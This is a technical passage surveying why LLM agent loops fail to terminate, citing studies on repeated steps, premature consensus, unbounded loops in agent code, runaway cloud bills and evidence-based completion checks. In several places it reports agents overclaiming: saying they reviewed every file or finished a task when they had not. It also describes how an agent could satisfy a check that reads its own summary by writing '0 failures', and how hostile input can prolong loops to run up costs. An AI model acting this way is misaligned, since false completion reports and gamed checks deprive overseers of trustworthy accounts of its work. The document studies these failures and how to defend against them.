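In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with expert annotators to analyse 150 traces, which are records of complete runs. They identified 14 types of failure in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the task. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

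Three of the 14 types concern stopping. Repeated steps account for 15.7 per cent of the failures in the latest version of the paper, unawareness of termination conditions for 12.4 per cent, and premature termination for 6.2 per cent. The first two together are more than four times as common as the third. The shares of all 14 types add up to 100 per cent, so they are proportions of the failures found, not the chance that a run will fail in each way. A repeated step may waste only a little time before the agents move on.

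The figures come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their contexts private, and it drops step repetition from its taxonomy because that failure presupposes a shared process. Separate agents can still loop, as the nine-day relay shows, but each agent's log may contain only short, successful runs, so someone has to combine the logs to see the cycle.

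### When the group agrees too soon

Some groups stop when their members agree. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Like a single agent, the group may stop too early, in this case because its members agree on a wrong answer. This is called premature consensus.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding and other fields for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026). The groups of agents failed on 3,543 of them, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. Of these debates, 94.9 per cent had problems with recovery, such as ignoring a correction, and 83.4 per cent had problems with consensus or the final decision.

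Agents in successful debates made errors too, but then corrected them. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 successful debates for comparison and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent. After adjustment for differences in the tasks, reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent. But premature consensus occurred in 71 per cent of failed debates and 20 per cent of successful ones, and a misreading of the question persisted through 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones.

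Many failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Groups whose initial majority was wrong ended with the right answer only about a third of the time, while groups whose initial majority was right lost the right answer about 9 per cent of the time. Further rounds often reinforced a shared mistake, so a higher round limit would not necessarily help. Larger groups did not fail significantly less often when Pitre and colleagues compared teams of three and seven. Letting the agents retrieve documents had a far larger effect, lowering the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require several sources.

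These results come from structured debates among open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, and language models did much of the labelling. The results may not carry over to agents that work for hours on shared files, but they are a good reason not to treat agreement in a debate as proof of completion. Pitre and colleagues also advise against using the agents' stated confidence to decide when to stop, because it rises even when the answers are wrong.

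They instead recommend checking the evidence before the group settles on an answer, and they tested whether a program could detect when a check was needed. They used a small statistical model to predict premature consensus one round before it began, based only on patterns in the answers, such as disagreement and changes of mind. Its predictions were correct for about 66 per cent of debates, compared with 56 per cent for a program that never gave a warning.

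## How often do real agent programs lack a working limit?

A developer can limit any of the loops described so far, including an endless debate, with a counter or a clock. Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 public code repositories for agent programs whose developers had not done so. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 of the repositories (0.7 per cent).

They call such a failure an infinite agentic loop. It is a repeated path through an agent program that can keep making costly calls, or keep adding to stored text, without an effective bound. An effective bound is a limit on steps, time or cost that covers the whole repeated path and doesn't depend on the model's output.

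The IAL-Scan tool reads source code without running it, so it can find places where a run could continue forever, but it can't show that any run has done so.

### How IAL-Scan finds the loops

Searching the code for the word `while` would not reliably find the risky loops, because most loops in an agent program are harmless and some of the risky ones contain no loop command. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a loop by writing one line that connects the model's node to the tools' node and another that connects the tools' node back to the model's.

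IAL-Scan handles this in six stages:

1. It parses every Python file and records the model calls, tool calls, conditions for repeating, additions to stored text, exits and limits.
2. It adds connections that exist only inside a framework, such as a tool that the developer registers in one file and the framework calls later. Hou and colleagues wrote descriptions of eight frameworks for this purpose.
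3. It builds a graph. Each costly call, growing list and loop condition becomes a node, and an edge means that one can lead to another.
4. It looks for groups of nodes in which a path leads from every node to every other, known as strongly connected components. Each group is a possible loop. Exits and limits play no part at this stage.
5. It discards ordinary loops, such as those that page through search results, and keeps those that an agent can reach and that make costly calls or accumulate text.
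6. It checks whether a limit covers the cycle.

The last stage is the hardest, because a limit can appear in the middle of a loop without limiting it. Suppose a developer reruns the footbridge agent until an evaluator accepts its answer:

```
passed = False
while not passed:
    answer = run_agent(question, max_turns=20)
    passed = evaluator(answer)
```

The cap of 20 turns resets on every pass through the `while` loop, as the counters in the archive search did with each new plan, so IAL-Scan treats the outer loop as not covered by a limit. It treats a loop the same way when the only exit depends on the model's output, as in the bisheng code that searches the web until the model stops requesting tools.

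GPT-5.5 then reads an extract of the code around each remaining cycle. It can only remove candidates, and only for a reason the extract supports, such as a fixed limit. Finally, two of the researchers inspect the remaining candidates.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Repositories collected | 6,549 |
| Candidates after the analysis of the code | 340, in 264 projects |
| Reports after the language model's review | 74 |
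| Failures that the researchers confirmed | 68, in 47 projects |

The two researchers labelled the 74 reports independently and agreed on 94.6 per cent of them before discussing the rest. All six false alarms were real cycles with a limit that was hard to see. In one, the developer relied on a default cap of three iterations, and in two others the counter was outside the loop body.

### Which programs had no limit

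LangGraph projects account for 23 of the 68 failures and AutoGen projects for 22. The rest come from LlamaIndex (6), LangChain's AgentExecutor (5), CrewAI (4), the OpenAI Agents SDK (4), Google's Agent Development Kit (3) and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel (1). These counts don't measure which frameworks are riskier, because a more popular framework will have more failures even if its users are just as careful.

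LangGraph accounts for 23 failures despite its default recursion limit, which IAL-Scan accepts as a bound if it covers the cycle. A `while` loop inside a single node can avoid that limit because LangGraph counts the whole loop as one super-step. The published breakdown doesn't show how many of the 23 failures have this form.

Hou and colleagues also sorted the failures by what repeats:

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
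|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Calling tools again and again | 16 | 11 |
| Agents chatting without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Rerunning, delegating to or evaluating an agent | 5 | 4 |

Some projects contain several failures, most noticeably in the fifth row, where two projects account for all seven. Counting projects rather than failures therefore better shows how many developers made each mistake. By that count, unlimited chat between agents is the most common.

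All 68 failures lack an effective bound by definition. The other causes overlap. In 28 cases, a tool's result determines whether the loop retries, and in 26 the model's output determines when it stops. In 23 cases, the loop is missing an exit. In 19, each pass adds to the message history or other stored text, which may fill the context window.

### A retry loop that discards its errors

One confirmed failure is in LiteRAG, a project whose planner asks a model for a plan and then parses the reply. Simplified, the code works like this:

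```
success = False
while not success:
    while not success:
        reply = model(prompt)
        try:
            plan = parse(reply)
            success = True
        except ParserError:
            pass                 # discard the error and try again
    if plan is rejected:
        success = False          # return to the model
```

In the best case, the model returns a well-formed plan, the parser accepts it, and both loops end after one call. If the reply is malformed, `parse` raises an error, which the `except` line catches and ignores. `success` is still false, so the inner loop calls the model again. If a plan parses correctly but is then rejected, the last line also leads to another call. No retry cap, timeout or token budget limits the repeated calls in either case.

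Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose 95 per cent of replies parse correctly, each attempt is independent, and no plan is rejected. The chance of needing more than three calls is then 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if a particular request always leads to a malformed reply, perhaps because it contains a character that the parser can't handle, the loop never ends. The developer would see thousands of runs finish quickly before encountering such a request.

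To fix this code, the developer needs one counter for all the model calls, set to zero before the outer loop begins. A cap on the inner loop alone would not work, because its count would restart after every rejected plan.

An assistant in Nvidia's AI Blueprints, a collection of model applications, shows how a repair can keep a loop running. It calls a model inside a `while True` loop and exits when the reply contains text or a tool call. If the reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again. This is sensible for one empty reply, but if the replies stay empty, the program keeps adding the same message and sending the model a longer conversation.

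### Why 0.7 per cent is an uncertain figure

Hou and colleagues' collection contains only Python applications built with one of the eight frameworks and with at least one star (a user's bookmark) on GitHub. It leaves out private company code and agents written in other languages. Each repository counts equally, whether it is an abandoned experiment or a program with thousands of users, so the affected share of agents in use could be much larger or smaller than the 0.7 per cent found among repositories.

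The figure also excludes agents that make no progress but eventually hit a limit. Even a high limit counts, so an agent that could waste a thousand steps before stopping would not be recorded as a failure.

IAL-Scan missed at least seven failures. Hou and colleagues found these by giving the 264 projects with candidates to two other systems, both using GPT-5.5. One was the coding agent Codex, which could examine a whole repository, and the other was a plain model that read the files one at a time. The researchers checked 239 places that only these systems had flagged and found the seven failures among them.

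That check was limited. Codex ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the projects, and the plain model read only 12,958 of the projects' 34,634 Python files. Neither system examined the other 6,285 repositories, where IAL-Scan had found no candidate, so any failure there would have gone unnoticed.

The language model's review adds some randomness. Hou and colleagues ran the full procedure three times on those 264 projects. The code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the model's review kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The third run also kept ten other reports. The original run had only six false alarms, so the model must have discarded at least four of those ten in that run. The headline result is based on a manual review of the original run's 74 reports, so some of the 266 discarded candidates may also be real failures.

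Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures while using about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan, and the plain model found 23. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because it includes only failures that IAL-Scan had already found.

The figure might also be too high, because the researchers confirmed each failure by reading the code, without having to reproduce an endless run. A hosting service may cut off a process after ten minutes, or a prepaid account may run out of money, and neither limit would appear in the repository. But a developer who relies on such a limit can't control where in the task the agent stops.

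### Why another survey reports 94.1 per cent

Liu examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub, using a checker derived from the λ_A calculus, and found 94.1 per cent of them "structurally incomplete". This doesn't mean that 94.1 per cent of agents can run forever. A configuration is a file that lists an agent's settings, such as its model, instructions and tools, and the checker reports an error if the file lacks something that λ_A needs to describe a working agent:

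| What the checker reported | Configurations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for ending the run | 483 | 57.8% |
| Empty instructions | 282 | 33.8% |
| No model named | 51 | 6.1% |
| A faulty step limit | 1 | 0.1% |

Some files have more than one error, so the rows add up to more than the 786 files with errors. An agent with no instructions or no model is incomplete, but it isn't stuck in a loop. If a file doesn't mention a step limit, the checker gives a warning, which doesn't count towards the 94.1 per cent.

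A missing tool for ending the run is often harmless, because CrewAI, whose files make up 53 per cent of the sample, ends runs in its own code.

After taking such mechanisms into account, Liu divides the 483 files into three groups. In 300 of them, the framework handles termination. Another 95 have a cap but no normal exit, so the agent may stop only when it reaches the cap. In the remaining 88, or 10.5 per cent of the whole sample, the checker found no stopping mechanism. This percentage is the closest to what IAL-Scan measures, but it is still about 15 times as high as 0.7 per cent.

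Part of the remaining gap comes from what each study examined. IAL-Scan checks the Python code and counts any limits set there, whereas Liu's main survey covers only the configuration files. Hou and colleagues also excluded frameworks, tutorials and isolated examples. Liu's sample draws on major repositories, including those of CrewAI, LangChain and AutoGen, and a file meant to demonstrate one feature has less need to be complete.

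Liu tested how much the missing code matters by inspecting 50 errors from projects that don't use CrewAI. The setting really was missing in 27 cases, a precision of 54 per cent. In the other 23, the Python code or an environment variable (a setting stored outside the program) supplied it. Liu then extended the checker to also read the Python code, which removed 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96 per cent. On a larger sample of 175 errors, precision rose from 51 to 100 per cent.

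The larger result is less independent than it looks because Liu judged the CrewAI errors from general knowledge of how the framework works instead of inspecting each project, and the extended checker relies on similar knowledge.

The 54 per cent is also weak evidence about the 88 files without a stopping mechanism, because all 50 errors in that test concerned instructions, models or step limits, not a missing tool for ending the run. Liu estimates that fewer than 5 per cent of the 88 are false alarms, but doesn't report inspecting them separately. The counts of step-limit errors also conflict. The survey found only one among all 835 files, yet the sample of 50 errors contains 14.

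To test the checker, Liu removed or broke settings in ten working configurations, such as the model or the tool for ending the run. The checker found all 42 faults and raised no false alarms on the originals. It therefore reliably detects settings missing from a file, but a file is often only part of the program.

### Runs that did get out of hand

An accounting agent entered a runaway loop, made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour, and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. The loop also disrupted business transactions. No attacker was involved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company.

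The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. A typical model call takes one to three seconds, according to Liu, so an agent making calls one at a time could make at most 3,600 in an hour. This agent must have made many calls in parallel or used a service that responds faster than most models. At the same price and rate, a cap of 200 calls would have stopped it in under a minute, at a cost of about $670.

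According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), the loop began when the agent was correcting anomalies in a ledger and came across a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. If this account is correct, the case fits the most common pattern in Hou and colleagues' survey, a retry without a cap. But Churchill writes for a company that runs its own agents, and Help Net Security doesn't give a cause for the loop.

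Developers have reported other runaway loops in public forums. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 report from CrewAI users about delegation that led to an infinite loop, and a 2026 report from LangGraph users about an agent "infinite looping until recursion limit error is hit". LangGraph's limit evidently stopped the loop, but only after the agent had used every step it was allowed.

The cost of a runaway loop depends more on how often it makes calls and the price of each call than on how long it runs. The relay between Ash and Flux ran for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, while the accounting agent spent $50,000 in under an hour.

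The price of a call can also rise steeply within one run. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an estimate by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. In the example, a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100.

These cases show that runaway loops happen, but not how often. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need records of the many runs that stopped without trouble. Companies have little reason to publish a small loss, so the known cases probably overrepresent large losses.

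### When someone prolongs a loop on purpose

An attacker can exploit a missing limit without access to the agent's code. An agent's next action depends on the text it reads, so hostile text in a request or document can keep it working long after it should have stopped. The same missing limit that allows accidental loops also lets an outsider spend the owner's money or keep the service too busy for other users.

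OWASP calls the wider problem "unbounded consumption" and moved it from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. The category also includes attacks that don't involve an agent loop, so the change in rank doesn't measure how often anyone prolongs a loop.

The security company Forcepoint simulated such an attack on a research agent. Without a call budget or a limit on how far it could extend its search, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, and stopped only because the demonstration capped calls at 500. An agent with both limits, and a check that ended the run when its task list grew too quickly, made one call at a cost of $0.02. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this particular attack outside a simulation.

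An effective bound holds whatever the model outputs, so it works against hostile input as well as accidents. But an attacker can still use up the whole allowance on every run. If each run can cost up to $5 and a user can start 1,000 runs, the possible loss is $5,000, so a service open to strangers also needs a limit per user.

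## How can an agent tell that its task is finished?

A step cap stops a run after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the task is finished. To stop at the right time, the system has to detect when the work is complete. Most agents rely on the model to signal this, and its signal is often wrong.

### Premature stops and missed stops

An agent can stop before its task is done, or carry on after the answer is ready. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both errors as part of a system that looks for the causes of failed runs.

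They call stopping too early premature termination. A run contains this error if

¬ goalMet(*output*_last, endReq(*H*))

where *H* is the history of the run, endReq(*H*) is the set of requirements for ending that the instructions contain, and *output*_last is the final output. The formula is true when the final output doesn't meet the requirements.

Carrying on too long is a termination miss, or missed stop. A run contains it if

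∃ *n*_f ∈ *N*_output : |*N*_post| > 0 ∧ continued(*n*_f, *N*_post)

The run contains a final answer *n*_f, and the steps the agent took after it, *N*_post, include more reasoning or tool calls.

In the footbridge example, an agent that answers "1987" when the user asked for the exact date has stopped prematurely. An agent that answers "14 April 1987" but requests both files again in the same reply has failed to stop when it should, because the tool call makes the harness continue the loop.

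The definitions are less precise than their notation makes them look. A wrong date in the right format could pass goalMet, because the requirements come from the instructions, which don't contain the right date. The definitions also treat an agent as having missed its stopping point if it answers, checks its work and corrects a mistake, but not if it reads the date and never states it.

A language model also has to judge whether `goalMet` and `continued` are true. Bi and colleagues tested their system on 303 runs, each with an injected failure of one of ten types. With GPT-5.1, the system identified the right type in 45.9 per cent of runs, compared with 18.2 per cent for the same model reading the whole record at once.

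Premature stops are common even among strong coding agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on tasks that included reviewing a set of files. In 67.9 per cent of runs the agent didn't read every file, and in 80.4 per cent of those (about 55 per cent of all runs) its final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

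An agent may report success when it has failed, and a second model reading the record may miss the error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a program can check the database afterwards. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8 per cent of failures were cases where the agent reported success but the database showed otherwise. Language models used as judges treated long sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

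### Why a cap corrects neither error

A premature stop happens before the agent reaches its step cap. If `minutes.txt` is missing and the model guesses the date at step 2, the user gets the same wrong answer whether the cap is five steps or 500.

A cap on steps limits the waste from a missed stop. If the answer is ready at step 3 and the cap is 20, the agent can waste at most 17 steps. Lowering the cap to 5 reduces that to 2, but it also cuts off any question that needs 8 steps. No single cap suits both questions, because the right stopping point depends on what the agent has found.

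Extra steps can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as happened in the self-correction experiments. The harness then returns whatever answer the agent has when it reaches the step limit.

### What happens if an agent keeps revising

Zhang's formula for the effect of one revision extends to any number of rounds. Suppose each round repairs a wrong answer with probability 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability 0.05. These numbers are illustrative. If *e*ₜ is the share of wrong answers after *t* rounds, then

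*e*ₜ₊₁ = 0.7*e*ₜ + 0.05(1 − *e*ₜ) = 0.05 + 0.65*e*ₜ

The error rate stops changing when *e* = 0.05 + 0.65*e*, which gives *e* = 0.05/0.35, or about 14.3 per cent. With a repair probability *r* and a spoiling probability *s*, the general solution is

*e*ₜ = *e*\* + (1 − *r* − *s*)ᵗ(*e*₀ − *e*\*), where *e*\* = *s*/(*r* + *s*)

The starting error rate *e*₀ affects only the path to the limit:

| Rounds of revision | Error rate, starting at 50% | Error rate, starting at 5% |
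|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 24.1% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 18.4% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 14.8% | 14.2% |

The weaker model improves with every round, while the stronger one gets worse. After a hundred rounds, both would be at about 14 per cent. Individual answers would still be changing then, because each round would correct 4.3 per cent of all answers and make another 4.3 per cent wrong.

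A reliable check changes the limit that the error rate approaches. If the harness stopped at the first right answer, as in the earlier experiments with answer keys, the error rate after *t* rounds would be 0.7ᵗ × *e*₀. It would fall from 50 per cent to 1.4 per cent after ten rounds and continue towards zero.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same equation for accuracy. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The predictions fitted well, and final accuracy converged on the same value when they changed the starting accuracy. They showed the model only its latest answer in each round, so an agent that sees its whole history may not fix wrong answers and spoil right ones at constant rates.

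Figures in *SEPAL* (2026), which studies teams of models revising with a critic's comments, suggest that the rates change. The first round corrected 6.50 per cent of all examples and spoiled 3.19 per cent, raising accuracy from 72.59 to 75.91 per cent. The repair rate was therefore about 24 per cent and the spoiling rate 4.4 per cent, close to the illustrative numbers. At constant rates, accuracy would have reached about 81 per cent after four rounds, but it reached only 76.3 per cent. The first round probably fixes the easier mistakes, leaving the harder ones for later, so the simple model can make later rounds look more useful than they are.

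### When another round is worth its cost

In the model, one more round lowers the error rate by

*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₊₁ = (*r* + *s*)*e*ₜ − *s*

If a right answer is worth *v* and a round costs *c*, the round pays for itself when *v* times this reduction exceeds *c*, that is, when

*e*ₜ > (*s* + *c*/*v*) / (*r* + *s*)

Suppose a round costs 2 per cent of the value of a right answer. With the same illustrative probabilities, the threshold error rate is 0.07/0.35, or 20 per cent. A model that starts at a 50 per cent error rate gains 12.5, 8.1, 5.3, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points of accuracy in its first five rounds. It would gain 1.5 in the sixth, so it should stop after five. Each gain is 0.65 times the one before, so once a round isn't worth its cost, no later round is either. Even if rounds were free, a model that starts with an error rate below 14.3 per cent should not revise at all.

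This rule still amounts to a well-chosen cap, because *e*ₜ is an average over many tasks and every task gets the same number of rounds. Varying the number of rounds by task requires a signal about the work itself.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, use a score between 0 and 1 that reflects whether a program passes its tests and how much time and memory it needs. If *x* is the best score so far and *g*(*x*) its value, the value of being in that position at round *k* is

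*V*ₖ(*x*) = max{ *g*(*x*), −*c* + E[*V*ₖ₊₁(*x*′)] }

The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the expected value of continuing to a new best score *x*′, less the cost of a round. The harness stops when the first is at least as large as the second. The method caps the number of rounds, and the harness calculates these values by working backwards from the last permitted round, when it must stop.

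Hammar and colleagues keep the best program found so far, so a bad revision can't lower the score. They ran three models on 50 programming tasks for ten rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four. They report that their stopping rule is more cost-efficient than earlier ones. But the rule needs a score, and a harness has no comparable way to measure how close an agent is to finding the date of a footbridge contract.

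### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

A harness without a score can still measure how much each draft differs from the last. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Sahil Shrivastava turns every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the distance between consecutive drafts:

*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

Here *e*ₜ is the embedding of draft *t*. The distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction. From the second round onwards, the full version of the rule stops the loop if any of these conditions holds, checked in this order:

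1. The critic approves the draft.
2. The last two distances are both below 0.06.
3. A language model's quality score for the draft has not risen since the previous round.
4. The loop has reached its maximum of six rounds.

In one example, the question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the second condition ended the loop at round 4. The quality scores over the four rounds were 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62, so the loop returned a draft that scored slightly lower than the one before it.

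The proof of termination depends only on the fourth condition. It replaced Shrivastava's original claim that the exchange between writer and critic was a Banach contraction, a mapping that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction always leads to the same final point, so the drafts would have been certain to settle on one version. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that a language model shrinks distances in this way, and because its output varies between identical calls. In the experiments, the distances fell on average, but they fell at every step in only about 5 per cent of runs.

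Shrivastava compared stopping rules on the same drafts for 60 HotpotQA questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as writer, critic and judge:

| Rule | Mean rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between drafts, plus the cap | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four conditions | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
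| Always one round | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved more than a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. The full rule stopped sooner but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because it called the judge in every round. A rule that relied on the critic's approval always ran to the cap.

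The 38 per cent figure makes the distance rule look better than it is, because a fixed limit of three rounds saved more tokens at the same quality, and stopping after the first draft did better still. HotpotQA answers are short and leave little for revision to improve, so longer writing tasks might give a different result. The last row shows that a better draft often existed, but it could not be identified with any of the tested signals.

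Drafts can also stop changing because the model keeps making the same mistake. *TASR* (2026) studies agents that search for documents in rounds and stop when an answer repeats. About 3 per cent of runs stopped on a repeated wrong answer before the agent had found the paragraph it needed. Roughly half of these runs were fixed by letting the agent stop only when the estimated probability that its answer was right exceeded 25 per cent.

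### Making the agent show its evidence

A harness can require the agent to support each part of its answer, instead of looking for signs that the work has settled. In Jason Liu's version, Evidence-Carrying Termination (*When May an Agent Stop?*, 2026), the agent may end the run as complete only if a deterministic program can reconstruct its answer from the recorded results of its tool calls.

Suppose the user asks what the council paid for the footbridge in 1987, and two invoices give £41,000 and £6,500. The program compares three records:

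| Record | Who produces it | What it contains in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer, before the run | One required item, the total paid; two invoices as evidence; footbridge payments from 1987 only; addition as the permitted calculation |
| Ledger | The harness, during the run | A receipt for each tool call, with its result, its source, whether it succeeded and what it covers |
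| Certificate | The agent, when it proposes to stop | Total £47,500, from receipts 1 and 2, by addition |

The check then goes through these steps:

1. Confirm that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, by comparing digests (short codes calculated from the data, which change if the data change).
2. Confirm that every required item is there and that no forbidden item has been added.
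3. Look up each cited receipt, and confirm that the call succeeded and that the receipt covers the right subject and period.
4. Confirm that the contract permits the calculation.
5. Repeat the calculation and compare the result with the agent's value.

If every step succeeds, the program returns COMPLETE. Otherwise, it returns CONTINUE with a reason, which the agent can use to correct the problem. An invoice from 1988 would fail at step 3, and a total of £45,700 would fail at step 5. The program never evaluates the agent's prose, so the agent can't pass by sounding confident.

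Jason Liu first tested the decision to finish in isolation. He took 36 synthetic tasks, such as lookups, totals and comparisons over time, and made eight faulty versions of each, with faults such as a missing item, evidence about the wrong subject or an altered value. The agent should not have been allowed to finish in any of these 288 cases. Evidence-Carrying Termination approved none of them. The core of a termination critic from existing agent code approved 252 and declared the other 36 stuck. Both allowed all 36 faultless runs to finish.

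This gap reflects the critic's weakness more than the new method's strength. A rule that accepted any completion signal also approved 252, so the critic was no better than no check at all at detecting unsupported answers. The faults also matched the conditions that the new program was written to check. A language model that read the full record was a stronger competitor, approving 56 of the faulty cases, but it blocked half of the faultless runs from finishing.

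The second experiment let agents continue after a refusal. Each run began either with all the evidence in place or with a fault that the agent could still repair, and allowed four decisions and three further tool calls. The main analysis covers 22 tasks, each run three times from both starting points:

| Stopping method | Premature stops, out of 66 faulty starts | Supported completions, out of 132 runs | Refusals to finish, out of 66 faultless starts |
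|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The controller is a program that normally surrounds the critic and can attempt a recovery when the agent is stuck. Compared with the controller, the new method eliminated premature stops without reducing supported completions. Its five additional completions are weak evidence of an improvement, since the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0 to 9.1 percentage points.

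On average, the method took 0.9 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. That overhead is small for a question about invoices, but someone also has to write the contract. This is easy for "total paid in 1987" and much harder for "write a fair summary of the dispute", which has no calculation to repeat.

The guarantee holds only if the contract is adequate and the harness records the evidence accurately. If the developer forgets to require the year, the agent can pass with payments from the wrong year. If an invoice is wrong, the program will reproduce the wrong total. The experiments used generated data and a single model setup, so they don't show how often the method would help in ordinary use.

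### Evidence gates for coding agents

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to software development. An agent's report that its code is "tested" or "reviewed" has no effect until the harness has evidence for it that applies to the current version of the code. If the agent edits a file after the tests pass, the old result no longer counts.

Proof-or-Stop counted cases of "visible-pass/hidden-fail amplification", in which code passes the tests the agent can see but fails hidden ones. An ordinary loop with a computing budget produced 31 cases in 1,800 runs with injected faults, and the gated loop produced 2. A loop with a similar computing budget and a reviewer whose findings weren't binding produced 14. Adding a reviewer removed only about half of the cases, so much of the benefit seems to come from enforcing the review. According to the project page,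 the gate used only slightly more tokens than the non-binding review.

Proof-or-Stop is easier to apply to open-ended programming than Jason Liu's Evidence-Carrying Termination, because a developer doesn't have to specify every part of the answer in advance. But it guarantees less, because a passing test only shows that the code behaved correctly in the cases tested, whereas Evidence-Carrying Termination recalculates the value that the agent reports. Proof-or-Stop's 2 remaining failures in 1,800 can't be compared with Liu's 0 in 288, since the faults and baselines were different. Huang, Hsia and colleagues tested Proof-or-Stop with one family of models on 24 tasks, and much of their other evidence comes from using it on their own project.

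All such gates depend on the quality of their checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a vacuous check, which passes when the thing it should examine is absent. For example, a check for invented citations in a report will pass if the agent deletes the report. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own published collection of agent loops, all of which had been through review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the reporters (series of published judgments) in its reference list, so it never examined invented cases from other reporters.

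They also warn about checks that get their answer from the agent being checked. For example, a harness might require all tests to pass but read the number of failures from the agent's own summary. The agent can meet this strict requirement by writing "0 failures", so the harness has to run the tests itself.

After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks wrongly approved none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. But when they tried new kinds of damage on the same checks, 23.3 per cent got through. A perfect score on familiar faults, including the 0 of 288, is therefore little evidence of how well a check will catch unfamiliar ones.

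### Why a strict check still needs a cap

A completion check can prevent false completions (a safety property) without letting the agent reach a legitimate end (a liveness property). For example, a program that always returned CONTINUE would never approve an unsupported answer, but it would also never let the agent finish.

Even a good check may return CONTINUE forever. If a flood has destroyed one of the two invoices, no certificate can satisfy a contract that requires both. Each refusal is correct, but the refusals don't lower any quantity that could serve as a ranking function. The harness therefore has to count the steps as well:

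```
steps = 0
while steps < MAX_STEPS:
    certificate = take_step()
    steps = steps + 1
    if check(certificate, ledger, contract) == COMPLETE:
        return "complete"
    if no_recovery_available():
        return "stuck"
return "limit reached"
```

The "stuck" exit needs its own test, because a failed check doesn't show that the evidence is impossible to obtain. The agent might have cited the wrong receipt. A developer could declare an agent stuck once it has tried every available source, but an agent that searches the web has no complete list of sources to try, so the cap has to end the run.

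A coding experiment shows that a completion check can provide safety without liveness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, built a gate that approves a result only if the identifiers of the task, the code, the report and the review all match. They tested it on 20 real programming problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. None of the 19 runs they could score reached the approved end state, although 7 had produced code that passed hidden tests. An ordinary agent without the gate solved 14 of the 20 problems.

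In 8 of the 19 runs, the gate rejected the agent's report because of its format or its reference to the code, though some of that code was correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should fill in such details so that the model doesn't have to copy long identifiers exactly. They shortened the study after seeing interim results, so the success rates are only exploratory. But no run finished under the gate's own rules, and only the time limit ensured that every run would end.

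Reporting requirements can cut short unfinished work in the same way. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a gate required agents to include a progress marker in their messages. It ended 22.7 per cent of runs because a marker was missing and only 1.6 per cent because the agent claimed completion too early. When a marker was missing, the agent was typically still clarifying the task.

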